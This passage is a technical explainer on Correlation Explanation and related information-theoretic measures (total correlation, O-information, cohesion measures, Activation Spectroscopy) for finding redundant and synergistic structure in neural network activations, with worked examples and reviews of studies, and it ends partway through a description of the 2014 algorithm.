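# Correlation Explanation (CorEx) and related latent factor models for finding structure in learned representations

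## What CorEx measures and what it looks for

Correlation Explanation (CorEx) is a family of statistical methods for finding a few hidden factors behind many observed variables. The methods choose factors so that knowing the factors' values removes as much as possible of the statistical dependence among the observed variables. They are unsupervised, meaning they use no human labels. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) introduced the idea in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*. Researchers have since applied it to survey answers, gene expression, text, brain scans and, in a few mostly small studies, the inside of trained neural networks.

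A neural network consists of units that each output a number, called an activation, for a given input. Units are arranged in layers, and the full list of a layer's activations for one input is the layer's representation of that input. Training determines what each unit computes, but nobody assigns the units a meaning. If an analyst records a layer of several thousand units over ten thousand inputs, the result is a table with ten thousand rows, one per input, and several thousand unlabeled columns, one per unit.

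Some columns in such a table rise and fall together, and units that vary together may share a cause, such as a curved stroke in an image or a change of language in a text. Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, gave the standard illustration. Across a collection of images, noses and mouths are highly correlated because both appear when a face does, but among images that contain a face, they are approximately independent. "Face" is therefore a good factor, since it explains the correlation between noses and mouths. CorEx looks for variables that play this role, without anyone having to guess in advance that faces matter. Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, turned to CorEx because the tools they reviewed for interpreting networks needed either a particular input of interest or class labels.

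A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so when we treat its activations as random variables, the randomness comes from the choice of input. Every quantity below therefore describes a layer together with a set of inputs. The same layer can show quite different dependence between its activations on photographs of dogs than on photographs of street signs.

### Entropy and mutual information

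Entropy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, measures how uncertain a variable's value is:

H(X) = −E[log p(X)]

where E is the average over the possible values and p(X) the probability of the value that occurs. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The joint entropy H(X₁, X₂) applies the same formula to pairs of values, and the conditional entropy H(X₁|X₂) is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X₂.

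Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Two formulas for it are equivalent:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂) = H(X₁) − H(X₁|X₂)

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and positive otherwise. The ordinary correlation coefficient lacks this property because it measures only linear relationships. For example, if one unit's activation is the square of another's, and the other's is distributed symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero but their mutual information is positive, because the second activation determines the first.

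### From pairs to whole groups

Total correlation (TC) extends mutual information from two variables to any number. Satosi Watanabe introduced it in 1960, and other authors call it multi-information or multivariate mutual information. For observed variables X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) it is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(X) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

The first term is the uncertainty the variables would have if they were independent, and the second is their actual uncertainty. The difference measures how much information the variables share. For two variables, it equals their mutual information.

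The same quantity is also a divergence from independence. Take the true joint distribution p(x₁, …, xₙ) and compare it with the product p(x₁)·…·p(xₙ), which is the distribution that would hold if each variable kept its own behaviour but ignored the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is the average of the log of the ratio between them:

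TC(X) = E[ log ( p(X₁, …, Xₙ) / (p(X₁)·…·p(Xₙ)) ) ]

Splitting the logarithm gives back the difference of entropies. Because TC is a divergence, it is never negative, and it is zero only when all the variables are independent.

For example, if three binary units all copy one fair coin, each has an entropy of 1 bit, and the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. The joint entropy is only 1 bit, because the units are either all on or all off, so TC is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The divergence form also gives 2 bits. "All on" and "all off" each have a probability of 1/2, where independence would give 1/8, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 4, is 2. The *Total Correlation* page in the documentation of dit, a Python library for information theory, states the general pattern that n copies of a fair bit have a TC of n − 1 bits. TC therefore counts a piece of shared information once for every variable that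 carries it beyond the first.

The sum of the mutual information over all pairs can be larger or smaller than TC. The three copies form three pairs with 1 bit each, so the sum is 3 bits, while TC is 2. The sum is too small when two units follow two independent coins and a third is on exactly when the first two differ. Every pair of these units is independent, so the sum is 0, but any two units determine the third, and TC is 1 bit, as dit also computes. Information that several variables hold jointly and none of them holds alone is called synergy, and pairwise mutual information does not capture it. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) adopts TC because mutual information captures only pairwise relationships.

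Pairwise tables nonetheless remain a common way to describe a network. The protocol in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes the correlation between every two components, which for one of its networks makes a 512-by-512 matrix, and keeps the strongest neighbours of each component. It labels a pair "synergistic" when the correlation exceeds a threshold, but this label is unrelated to synergy as defined above. Such a matrix is easy to compute and read, but the analyst must still decide which links form a group, a step CorEx tries to automate.

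There is less evidence from direct experimental comparisons than from the mathematics. In *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*, Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022) simulated six variables, three independent and three linked in a chain, and tested whether several methods could recover the linked group. On purity, a score of clustering accuracy from 0 to 1, CorEx reached 0.83, while the pairwise methods and partial correlation (correlation after allowing for the other variables) scored 0.17 and 0.33. The test was very small, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for the pairwise methods themselves. Neighbours in a chain are pairwise dependent, so a different cut-off might well have found the group. The earlier example of two independent coins and a third unit that is on when they differ is a better argument, because every pair is independent and no choice of cut-off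 would help.

### What it means for a factor to explain dependence

Let Y be a candidate factor, a variable computed from the observed ones. The conditional total correlation TC(X|Y) is the dependence that remains among the Xᵢ for someone who knows Y:

TC(X|Y) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X|Y)

In practical terms, an analyst sorts the inputs into piles by their value of Y, measures TC inside each pile, and averages over the piles according to their size. If the result is zero, the variables are independent within every pile and Y accounts for all of their dependence. The explained total correlation is the drop:

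TC(X;Y) = TC(X) − TC(X|Y)

Ver Steeg and Galstyan write it with a semicolon as a reminder that X and Y have different roles and cannot change places. A few lines of algebra turn this definition into one that contains only mutual informations. Writing out both total correlations gives

TC(X;Y) = [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)] − [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|Y) − H(X|Y)]

and collecting the terms for single variables on one side and the joint terms on the other gives

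TC(X;Y) = Σᵢ [H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ|Y)] − [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

Each bracket is now a mutual information, so

TC(X;Y) = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y)

For the three copied units, let Y be the coin. Knowing the coin fixes every unit, so TC(X|Y) is 0 and the coin explains all 2 bits of total correlation. The last formula gives the same result, since Y shares 1 bit of information with each of the three units and 1 bit with the three together, and 3 − 1 = 2.

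Under this formula, a factor scores well only if it contains information that units share. If Y contains a bit of information that belongs to one unit only, that bit adds one to the sum and one to the term after the minus sign, so it cancels. If the bit belongs to three units, it adds three and subtracts one. *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) contrasts CorEx with the older InfoMax principle, which looks for a Y with as much information about X as possible. Memorising the data, noise included, satisfies the InfoMax goal perfectly, whereas CorEx has nothing to learn from a layer of independent units.

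A factor Y that copied the entire representation would get the maximum score, because knowing Y would leave no uncertainty about the representation and therefore no dependence within it. But such a factor would reveal no structure to the analyst. Ver Steeg and Galstyan prevent this by allowing Y only a small number of possible values, so that it has to summarise the representation.

Explained TC can never exceed TC(X), since the remaining dependence cannot fall below zero. Each factor therefore gives a lower bound on TC(X). If some Y explains 3 bits, the layer contains at least 3 bits of dependence. Explained TC can also be negative, because conditioning on a badly chosen factor can create dependence. For example, if Y records whether two independent fair coins match, the coins have a TC of 0, but someone who knows Y can infer one coin from the other, so TC(X|Y) is 1 bit and the explained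 TC is −1 bit.

Real data usually need several factors. If three units copy one coin and three others copy a second coin, the six units have a TC of 4 bits, and either coin alone explains 2 of them. The original CorEx puts each unit in a single group, gives each group its own factor, and adds up the TC that each factor explains within its group. The total is again a lower bound on TC(X). Kerby and colleagues rank the factors' importance by the TC each explains, and use the mutual information between a factor and each variable to judge which variables belong to it.

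"Explains" has a purely statistical sense here. Ver Steeg and Galstyan motivate the method by arguing that correlations must have a common cause. This is too strong as a general claim, because two variables can also depend on each other when one drives the other, as in the simulated chain above. The claim is true within one layer of an ordinary feedforward network, where the units do not act on one another, but it tells an analyst little because the network's input is a common cause of them all. An analyst wants to know whether something far smaller than the input accounts for the units' dependence.

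### Ten units and one factor

Activations are mostly continuous numbers, and the easiest continuous case is the Gaussian one, in which all the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Rowe and Day (2019), in *The Sampling Distribution of the Total Correlation for Multivariate Gaussian Random Variables*, give the formula in terms of variances and the covariance matrix. Once every variable has a variance of 1, it reduces to

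TC(X) = −½ log det R

where R is the correlation matrix, with ones on the diagonal and the pairwise correlations elsewhere, and det is its determinant. Independent variables have a determinant of 1 and so a TC of 0. As the variables line up, the determinant shrinks towards 0 and TC grows without limit. For two variables with correlation ρ the formula becomes −½ log(1 − ρ²), their mutual information.

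Take ten units that each correlate 0.8 with one hidden factor Y and have nothing else in common:

Xᵢ = 0.8·Y + 0.6·εᵢ

Here Y and the ten noise terms εᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1. Each unit also has a variance of 1 (0.64 from the factor and 0.36 from the noise), and any two units have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Their correlation matrix has nine eigenvalues of 0.36 and one of 0.36 + 10 × 0.64 = 6.76. The determinant is the product of these eigenvalues, 0.36⁹ × 6.76, or about 0.00069, so TC is about 3.64 nats.

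The factor should explain all of this, because only independent noise remains once Y is accounted for. The mutual informations confirm it. Each unit shares −½ log(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats with Y, which sums to 5.11 nats over all ten. Together, the ten units have only 1.47 nats of information about Y, because units after the first few add mostly redundant information. The difference is 3.64 nats.

Summing over pairs again overstates TC. Two units with a correlation of 0.64 share 0.263 nats, so the 45 pairs add up to about 11.9 nats, more than three times the true TC. If the group is built up one unit at a time, each new unit increases TC by the information it shares with all the earlier ones taken together. The tenth unit shares about 0.46 nats with the nine before it, whereas its nine separate pairs would contribute 2.37. The pairwise figure is larger because all nine pairs reflect the same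 underlying factor, which is therefore counted nine times.

In a real layer, Y is unobserved, so CorEx has to construct it from the activations. In the example, this can be done in principle by computing the probability of each value of Y given the ten activations, then drawing a value at random from that distribution. The drawn value has the same joint distribution with the ten units as the original factor did, so it also explains the full 3.64 nats. This is why CorEx allows its factors to be noisy functions of the observed variables.

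A TC estimate from a finite sample comes out above zero even when the variables are independent, because the sample contains chance correlations. Rowe and Day derive the exact distribution of this estimate for independent Gaussian variables. Their formula for its mean gives about 0.23 nats for ten units and 100 inputs, which is a tolerable error next to 3.64, but roughly 153 nats for 1,000 independent units and 2,000 inputs. A raw TC value for a wide layer therefore means little without knowing how many inputs were used to estimate it.

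### Where the idea came from

Watanabe's measure appeared while psychologists and physiologists were trying to apply Shannon's theory to perception. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between sense organ and brain recode their signals to reduce redundancy while losing relatively little information. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, extended the idea to learning. The senses provide large amounts of data without reward or correction, and he argued that the redundancy in this data provides the knowledge the brain uses to build its model of what usually happens.

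In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow still held that redundancy was important, but he thought he had been wrong earlier to put so much weight on compression. Brains have far more neurons at higher levels than in the optic nerve, which does not look like compression. He concluded that good coding should make hidden redundancy explicit, meaning regularities in how signals occur together rather than the easily noticed differences in how often each one occurs. TC measures only this hidden part. A unit that is silent on 99 inputs in 100 is very predictable, but it adds nothing to TC unless its rare activity goes along with that of other units.

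Ver Steeg presents CorEx as a way to make Barlow's idea precise, using Watanabe's TC to measure redundancy. In the 2014 paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried it on a personality survey in which about ten thousand people had rated fifty statements. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the test was designed to measure. The standard clustering methods they ran for comparison did not recover these groups exactly, even though they were given the correct number of groups. The result is good, but the survey was a favorable test because its designers had written the statements in five groups, whereas a hidden layer has no known grouping to check the results against.

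### Dependence and variance

Like principal component analysis (PCA), the usual technique for condensing many variables into a few, CorEx produces a short list of factors in order of importance. CorEx ranks its factors by how much of the dependence among the variables they account for, while PCA ranks its components by variance, or how much the data spread out along each one.

PCA and CorEx can find completely different factors. If an eleventh unit is added that is independent of the other ten and has a variance of 100, the first principal component is that unit by itself, because the pattern common to the ten has a variance of only 6.76. TC stays at 3.64 nats, and the best single factor for CorEx is still the one behind the ten. Rescaling every unit to a variance of 1 before running PCA fixes this case, though 0.36 of the variance of each of the original ten would still be noise that no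 other unit shares. Rescaling doesn't change TC, because multiplying a unit's activations by ten shifts its own entropy and the joint entropy by the same amount, and the shifts cancel.

The analyst's goal determines whether dependence is the better thing to explain. If a network detects something with one unit and no other unit carries information about it, that unit contributes nothing to total correlation (TC), even if it is the most important unit in the layer. Including it in a CorEx factor would not increase the TC that the factor explains.

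## Checking what the method assumes about dependence

In the 2014 paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan call CorEx "model-free", which is accurate in the sense that the analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how the data were generated, such as normal distributions, linear relationships or a list of likely causes. The method needs only the distribution of the variables, or independent samples from it. But a language model's activations for successive words of one text are not independent samples, so ten thousand words from twenty documents are weaker evidence than ten thousand words from ten thousand documents.

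The factors are much less free than the data. Depending on the version, CorEx imposes these restrictions on them:

| Restriction | Where it applies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| At most m factors | All versions | More than m separate sources of dependence |
| Only k values per factor | Versions with discrete factors (k = 2 throughout the 2014 experiments) | A factor that varies by degrees |
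| One factor per variable | The 2014 version | A unit that belongs to two groups |
| Factors independent of one another | The one-layer objective of 2017 | Two causes that tend to occur together |
| Factors linear in the variables | Linear CorEx, for continuous data | A factor that depends on a curve or a threshold |

The number m is only an upper limit on how many factors CorEx uses. If there were as many factors as variables and CorEx used them all, each factor would explain a single variable. A single variable has no total correlation (TC), so the score would be zero. The best solution therefore uses fewer factors and leaves the rest with nothing to explain. In a synthetic test with five groups of variables and ten available factors, Ver Steeg and Galstyan could easily identify and discard the unused factors.

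The rule of one factor per variable is more doubtful for a neural network, because units often respond to several unrelated things. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, mention units that respond to both cats and the fronts of cars. The 2014 algorithm has to put such a unit in one group. Its designers adopted the rule because it makes the total score a lower bound on TC(X), not because the computation required it to be feasible. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, relaxed the rule with weights that let a variable depend on several factors. They set the weights with a heuristic that worked well in their tests, but they had not determined how closely it approximates the intended quantity.

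The papers differ on whether factors should be independent. In 2014, Ver Steeg and Galstyan considered it an advantage that CorEx, unlike independent component analysis (ICA), did not require factors to be mutually independent. They thought ICA had not quite recovered the five personality traits in their survey because traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated. The 2017 objective penalises dependence among factors in the same layer, though a second layer can account for any dependence that remains.

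The number of values a factor can take is limited to keep it from copying the whole representation, which is easy to do in a finite sample. If an analyst records a layer on ten thousand inputs and no two produce the same activations, a factor with ten thousand values can assign a different value to each input. The factor then explains all of the TC in the sample, even if the units are independent and the sample's TC comes entirely from chance.

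### Flipping the arrows

CorEx computes its factors from the activations, so in a diagram of the computation the arrows run from X to Y. An analyst would usually like to read them in the other direction, with the factors generating the dependence among the units. Ver Steeg gives the condition under which this reading is consistent with the data:

TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = 0

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero. TC(X|Y) is zero when the variables are independent for someone who knows all the factors, and TC(Y) is zero when the factors are independent of one another. The joint distribution then splits into simple pieces:

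p(x, y) = Πⱼ p(yⱼ) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ|y)

Under this condition, the data can be generated by drawing each factor independently, then drawing each variable independently given the factors. Ver Steeg calls reading the model this way "flipping the arrows". Real data rarely meet the condition exactly, so one-layer CorEx minimizes the sum.

The TC(Y) term prevents one kind of memorising. If there are as many factors as units and each factor copies a different unit, TC(X|Y) falls to zero but TC(Y) rises to TC(X), so the sum is no better than for factors that contain no information. The term does not prevent a single factor from memorising the layer by taking a different value for each of its states, because the TC of one variable is zero. The number of values a factor can take must therefore still be limited.

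If a factor meets the condition, the recipe would reproduce the data, but the network may work quite differently. In the earlier example of ten Gaussian units, the factor that an analyst draws at random from the activations meets the condition exactly. Yet it cannot have caused the activations, because the analyst made it after recording them.

### What a positive score implies about shared causes

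Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, proved a result that holds when the score is high enough, even if it isn't perfect. They started from Hans Reichenbach's 1956 principle that if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. They represented causes as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. They also counted each variable as an ancestor of itself, which reduces Reichenbach's cases to the single claim that dependent variables must share an ancestor.

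To extend the principle to many variables, they choose a whole number c and compute

(1/c) · Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y)

Here Y must depend on the rest of the system only through X, which is true of any factor computed from the activations. If the expression is positive, at least c + 1 of the variables have a common ancestor in every graph that fits the data. With c = 1 the expression is the explained TC, so a positive CorEx score implies that at least two variables share an ancestor. With a larger c, a positive value requires more redundancy and supports a stronger conclusion.

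For three units that copy one coin, c = 2 gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 bits, so all three must have a common ancestor. For the ten Gaussian units, the information each unit gives about the factor sums to 5.11 nats, and their joint information is 1.47 nats, so the expression is positive only up to c = 3. The theorem therefore guarantees a common ancestor for only four units, although a single factor influences all ten. Steudel and Ay note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

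The result matters most when nobody knows how the variables came about. Within one layer of a network, the input is already an ancestor of every unit, so a positive score adds nothing about ancestry. The theorem also doesn't show that the ancestor is Y. An analyst who suspects that particular units in an earlier layer produce the dependence can test this directly by changing those units and seeing whether the dependence changes.

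### The exclusive-or case

Explained TC was used in neuroscience before CorEx. Steudel and Ay describe it as a measure of how redundant a group of elements is with respect to Y. It is positive when the elements' information about Y overlaps, and negative when they carry more information about Y together than the sum of what each carries alone (synergy). CorEx maximises this quantity, so it searches for redundancy and may do badly where the dependence is mostly synergy.

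The simplest such case is the earlier exclusive-or (xor) example, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and a third unit, X₃ = X₁ xor X₂, is on exactly when they differ. The three units have a TC of 1 bit, although every pair is independent. Their four equally likely states are 000, 011, 101 and 110.

A deterministic two-valued factor sorts these four states into two groups. If each group has two states, the factor always matches one of the units or its reverse. The other two units still determine each other within each group, so the factor explains nothing. If the factor instead singles out one state, say 000, it shares 0.311 bits with each unit, or 0.934 in total, and 0.811 bits with the three together. The difference, about 0.12 bits, is the most that a deterministic two-valued factor can explain. A noisy factor that responds to 000 only 85% of the time, and never to the other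 states, explains slightly more, about 0.17 bits.

Allowing a factor to take more values lets it explain more of the TC, but makes it less of a summary. A three-valued factor can explain 0.5 bits by giving two states their own values and merging the other two. A four-valued factor explains the full bit, but only by giving each state its own value. An analyst who raises k until the explained TC looks good may therefore not notice that the factor has only memorised the states.

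Two separate two-valued factors can also explain the data fully. If Y₁ copies X₁ and Y₂ copies X₂, the factors are independent and together determine all three units, so the condition for flipping the arrows holds exactly. It also holds for copies of X₁ and X₃, or of X₂ and X₃, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair as the real generators.

CorEx is unlikely to find any of these pairs. The 2014 version cannot represent them, because one of the units would need two factors. The 2015 version can, but it scores each factor's information about each variable separately to keep the computation manageable. X₃ shares no information with Y₁ alone or with Y₂ alone, so the correct solution gets a score of zero, the same as a solution with no factors. A low score is therefore weak evidence that units are independent.

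Even the assumption of a single common cause fails here. Steudel and Ay construct exclusive-or from three hidden coins, each of which influences only two of the three units. Each unit combines its two coins, and together the units have exactly the required distribution. They found it "somewhat surprising" that such an interaction needs no cause common to the whole group.

### Telling redundancy from synergy

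A second measure of dependence helps to detect such cases. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that is private to each variable:

DTC(X) = H(X) − Σᵢ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Like TC, it is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise. Subtracting it from TC gives the O-information, written Ω:

Ω(X) = TC(X) − DTC(X)

A positive Ω means redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative Ω means the reverse. Ω is always zero for two variables, so distinguishing the two kinds of dependence requires at least three.

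| Example | TC | Dual TC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one coin | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 bit |
| Ten Gaussian units with one factor | 3.64 nats | 0.97 nats | +2.67 nats |

In the copy example, each unit can be predicted exactly from the others, so no unit has uncertainty of its own and the dual TC equals the joint entropy, 1 bit. The same is true of exclusive-or, where both are 2 bits. The ten Gaussian units come out strongly positive, as expected for the kind of data CorEx handles well.

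Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that O-information (Ω) gives only the net balance of synergy and redundancy. If a layer contained three copied units and, independently of them, an exclusive-or triple, the two would cancel and Ω would be zero. Computing Ω on many small groups is safer than computing it once for a whole layer, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of units. A thousand units contain about 166 million triples.

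### Synergy in trained networks

Several groups have measured the balance in trained networks, mostly small ones. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) studied grokking in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, starts getting new examples right. Their network had one hidden layer of 250 units and learned to add two numbers modulo 97. They grouped the units into ten clusters, computed Ω for every combination of two or more clusters, and took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

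With weak weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small), redundancy was initially high and synergy low. Synergy then rose as redundancy fell, after which both fell and then rose again. When accuracy on new examples improved, synergy fell while redundancy kept rising. With stronger weight decay, the first rise in synergy led directly to generalisation. An early peak in synergy distinguished networks that would grok from those that would not, although Clauw and colleagues say this result needs checking with more models and statistical tests.

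These numbers exaggerate both synergy and redundancy because they are the extremes of 1,013 estimates, one for each combination of the ten clusters. The estimation method, a Gaussian copula, converts each variable's values to ranks, maps the ranks onto a bell curve and then uses only the correlations between pairs. It can detect synergy when one variable is roughly the sum of two independent ones, but it would estimate Ω as zero for an exclusive-or triple, where all the correlations are zero. Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic groups of units by themselves to test whether they caused generalisation. In the networks where synergy led directly to generalisation, these groups did not differ much from the remaining units, so the causal question remains open.

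*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) tracked Ω for a model's class scores rather than its hidden units. The models were tensor networks, which come from quantum physics and build a large function from a chain of small arrays. On pictures of clothing, Ω turned sharply positive around the eighth or ninth pass of training, when the model appeared to grok. On hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, Ω stayed negative even after the model had fitted the data, and the paper links this to limited generalisation. The clothing result is consistent with the late rise in redundancy that Clauw and colleagues saw. Two tasks are too few to show that a positive Ω generally indicates successful learning.

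Studies differ on where synergy is concentrated in a network. In an earlier paper, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo found mostly redundancy in the first layer of an image classifier and mostly synergy in the last. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, in which the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers were mainly redundant. Untrained networks lacked this pattern, and disabling synergistic attention heads (components that move information between words) damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

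In the language-model study, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each head's output to its length. Instead of O-information, they measured how much information the lengths for two heads jointly carried about their own next values. To separate redundancy from synergy, they took redundancy to be the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources carry separately. Riedl and Rosas note that in general this is only an upper bound on redundancy. In the basic two-source calculation, overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount, so the absolute amounts are less reliable than the comparison between layers. The study is still a reason to check for synergy before fitting CorEx to the middle of a language model.

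### Three traps with activations

**Total correlation depends on the choice of coordinates.** Rescaling a unit leaves TC unchanged, but mixing units can change it. Rotating the ten Gaussian units to their principal components makes the coordinates independent and reduces TC from 3.64 nats to zero, without losing any information. Rotation can also create dependence. If two independent Gaussian variables with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 are rotated by 45 degrees, the new variables have a correlation of 0.8 and a TC of 0.51 nats.

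Whether the units are the right coordinates depends on where they are in the network. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, for example setting negative activations to zero, and rotating the activations before this step would change what the network computes. Between two linear steps, one can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the outputs, but TC may be completely different. It is also a mistake to compress a layer with principal component analysis (PCA) before fitting a Gaussian version of CorEx. The principal components are uncorrelated on the data that produced them, so there is no dependence left for a Gaussian method to explain.

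**Exact relationships make continuous total correlation infinite.** Two binary units that copy each other share at most 1 bit, but two continuous units that copy each other share infinitely many, since one fixes the other to every decimal place. In the Gaussian formula, the determinant becomes zero and its logarithm diverges. Many networks also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean across units and so leaves an exact linear relationship among them. A layer that expands 500 numbers linearly into 2,000 contains many such relationships. Having too few inputs can also create them in the sample. With 2,000 units and 1,000 inputs, the estimated correlation matrix always has a determinant of zero, even if the units are independent.

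Adding a little noise makes TC finite, but its value depends on the noise level. For two identical units with a variance of 1, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a TC of 1.96 nats. Reducing the noise to 0.01 gives 4.26 nats, and every further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 nats. A TC value for nearly duplicate units is therefore uninformative unless the analyst states the noise level or the rounding. Removing duplicate and constant units before the analysis avoids part of the problem.

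**Mixing kinds of input can create or hide dependence.** Suppose two units each switch on for 90% of inputs that are computer code and 10% of inputs that are prose, and are independent within each kind. In an equal mixture of code and prose, their mutual information is 0.32 bits. CorEx could correctly explain this with a factor for "code or prose", but that factor reflects the analyst's choice of inputs as much as the network. Mixing can also hide dependence. If the two units have the same value on code and opposite values on prose, they can share 1 bit within each kind but be independent in the mixture, because the kind of input acts as the third variable of an exclusive-or. Kerby and colleagues cluster the inputs before fitting CorEx because interactions can change across the data. A simple check for both problems is to compare TC within each known kind of input with TC in the mixture.

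### Looking for synergy directly

Two of the researchers behind CorEx have also worked on methods for the dependence it tends to miss. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, split TC according to how many variables an interaction involves. They use a series of quantities called cohesion measures:

C⁽ᵏ⁾(X) = [Σ H(X_A) over all groups A of k variables] / (n−1 choose k−1) − H(X)

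In this formula k is the size of the groups, not the number of values of a factor. For k = 1 the measure is TC. It never increases as k grows, and each drop is the dependence that appears at the next group size. For exclusive-or, C⁽¹⁾ and C⁽²⁾ are both 1 bit and C⁽³⁾ is zero, so the whole bit appears at groups of three. For three copies of a coin, C⁽¹⁾ is 2 bits and C⁽²⁾ is 0.5 bits, so the measure assigns 1.5 bits to pairs and 0.5 bits to the triple, although the copies have no synergy.

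Computing the entropy of every group is infeasible for more than a few variables. Neural Information Decomposition (NID) instead trains neural networks to predict each variable from the others, starting with small sets of predictors and building up to larger ones. The improvement in prediction at each stage estimates the dependence at that size. Its designers say the match between stage and group size is only approximate, because the operation that combines predictors can let through some information from larger groups.

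Reing and colleagues' main synthetic test extends exclusive-or to longer strings of coins. All the variables but one are independent fair coins, and the last is their parity, which records whether the number of heads is odd or even. A model that learns this rule predicts the last variable perfectly, and any other model does no better than chance. They gave several standard models about 100,000 samples each. Three recurrent networks, which read the variables one at a time, learned the rule for 5 and 10 variables but did no better than chance at 15 and 20. Most of the models that predict each variable from the earlier ones did learn the larger versions. General-purpose models can therefore miss a perfectly regular pattern, even with plenty of data. Reing and colleagues also applied NID to recordings from a salamander's retina, but left a full test on artificial networks for later work.

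In another 2021 paper, *Influence Decompositions for Neural Network Attribution*, the same researchers sorted the influence of a classifier's inputs by how many inputs must change together to alter the classification. They demonstrated the method on networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs.

Activation Spectroscopy, the method that Reing and colleagues presented in 2025, applies a similar idea to hidden units. It reduces each unit to two values, +1 and −1, and treats one of the network's output scores as a function f of the resulting pattern. Any such function is a weighted sum of products:

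f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · Π_{i∈S} xᵢ

The sum runs over all sets S of units, and the weight f̂(S) is called a Fourier coefficient. With values of +1 and −1, a product of two units is their exclusive-or (up to a change of sign), and longer products are parities. If the output depends only on whether two units differ, the pair has all the weight and each unit alone has none. The method therefore finds the kind of joint effect that pairwise measures and CorEx tend to miss. Unlike CorEx, it needs an output to explain, so it finds groups of units that matter for that output rather than groups that vary together.

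With n units there are 2ⁿ sets, too many to examine individually. Reing and colleagues adapted the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which estimates the combined weight of a family of sets from samples and discards the family if the weight is small. For neural networks, they restricted the calculation to activation patterns that occur on real inputs, because random patterns would show little about normal operation. They also removed sets whose large weights are due only to redundancy. For example, if the layer already contains a unit X₃ that equals the product of X₁ and X₂, the method keeps the explanation that uses X₃ alone.

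On synthetic functions with known answers, the method usually beat standard ways of scoring the importance of inputs. In one test, four variables mattered and 96 were noise. With 1,000 samples, the method's importance scores differed from the true ones by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. With 50 samples, the differences were 0.19 and 0.25, and the method reliably found only the largest effects. On a digit classifier trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the groups it found became smaller and more redundant as dropout increased. This is plausible, since a network that may lose any unit needs spare copies of its information.

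The largest test used a version of the language model RoBERTa that other researchers had adapted to recognise emotions in text. Reing and colleagues searched its tenth layer, found groups of up to four units, and altered the units' activations on 6,400 sentences. For 32.4% of the sentences, altering at least one of the groups changed the predicted emotion. The main text gives no rate for randomly chosen groups, so it is hard to tell how much these groups differ from random ones. The evidence for joint effects is even weaker, because altering units one at a time and altering them as a group gave different results in only 0.96% of cases. In one of these cases, changing a single unit switched the prediction, but changing it along with two others did not. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the units act jointly.

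Reducing each activation to +1 or −1 may also lose information. In every experiment, each pattern of +1s and −1s corresponded to exactly one continuous representation. The researchers found this reassuring but were unsure how far it would generalise. In a wide layer, it is weak evidence that no information is lost, because with hundreds of units almost every input produces its own pattern, whether or not the exact sizes of the activations matter to the network.

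## Fitting the original algorithm, step by step

The 2014 version of CorEx takes a table of discrete values, so an analyst must first divide each continuous activation into a few levels, such as off and on. The algorithm then jointly learns which variables belong to which factor and how each factor's value depends on its variables.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan write the goal as

maximise Σⱼ TC(X_Gⱼ; Yⱼ)

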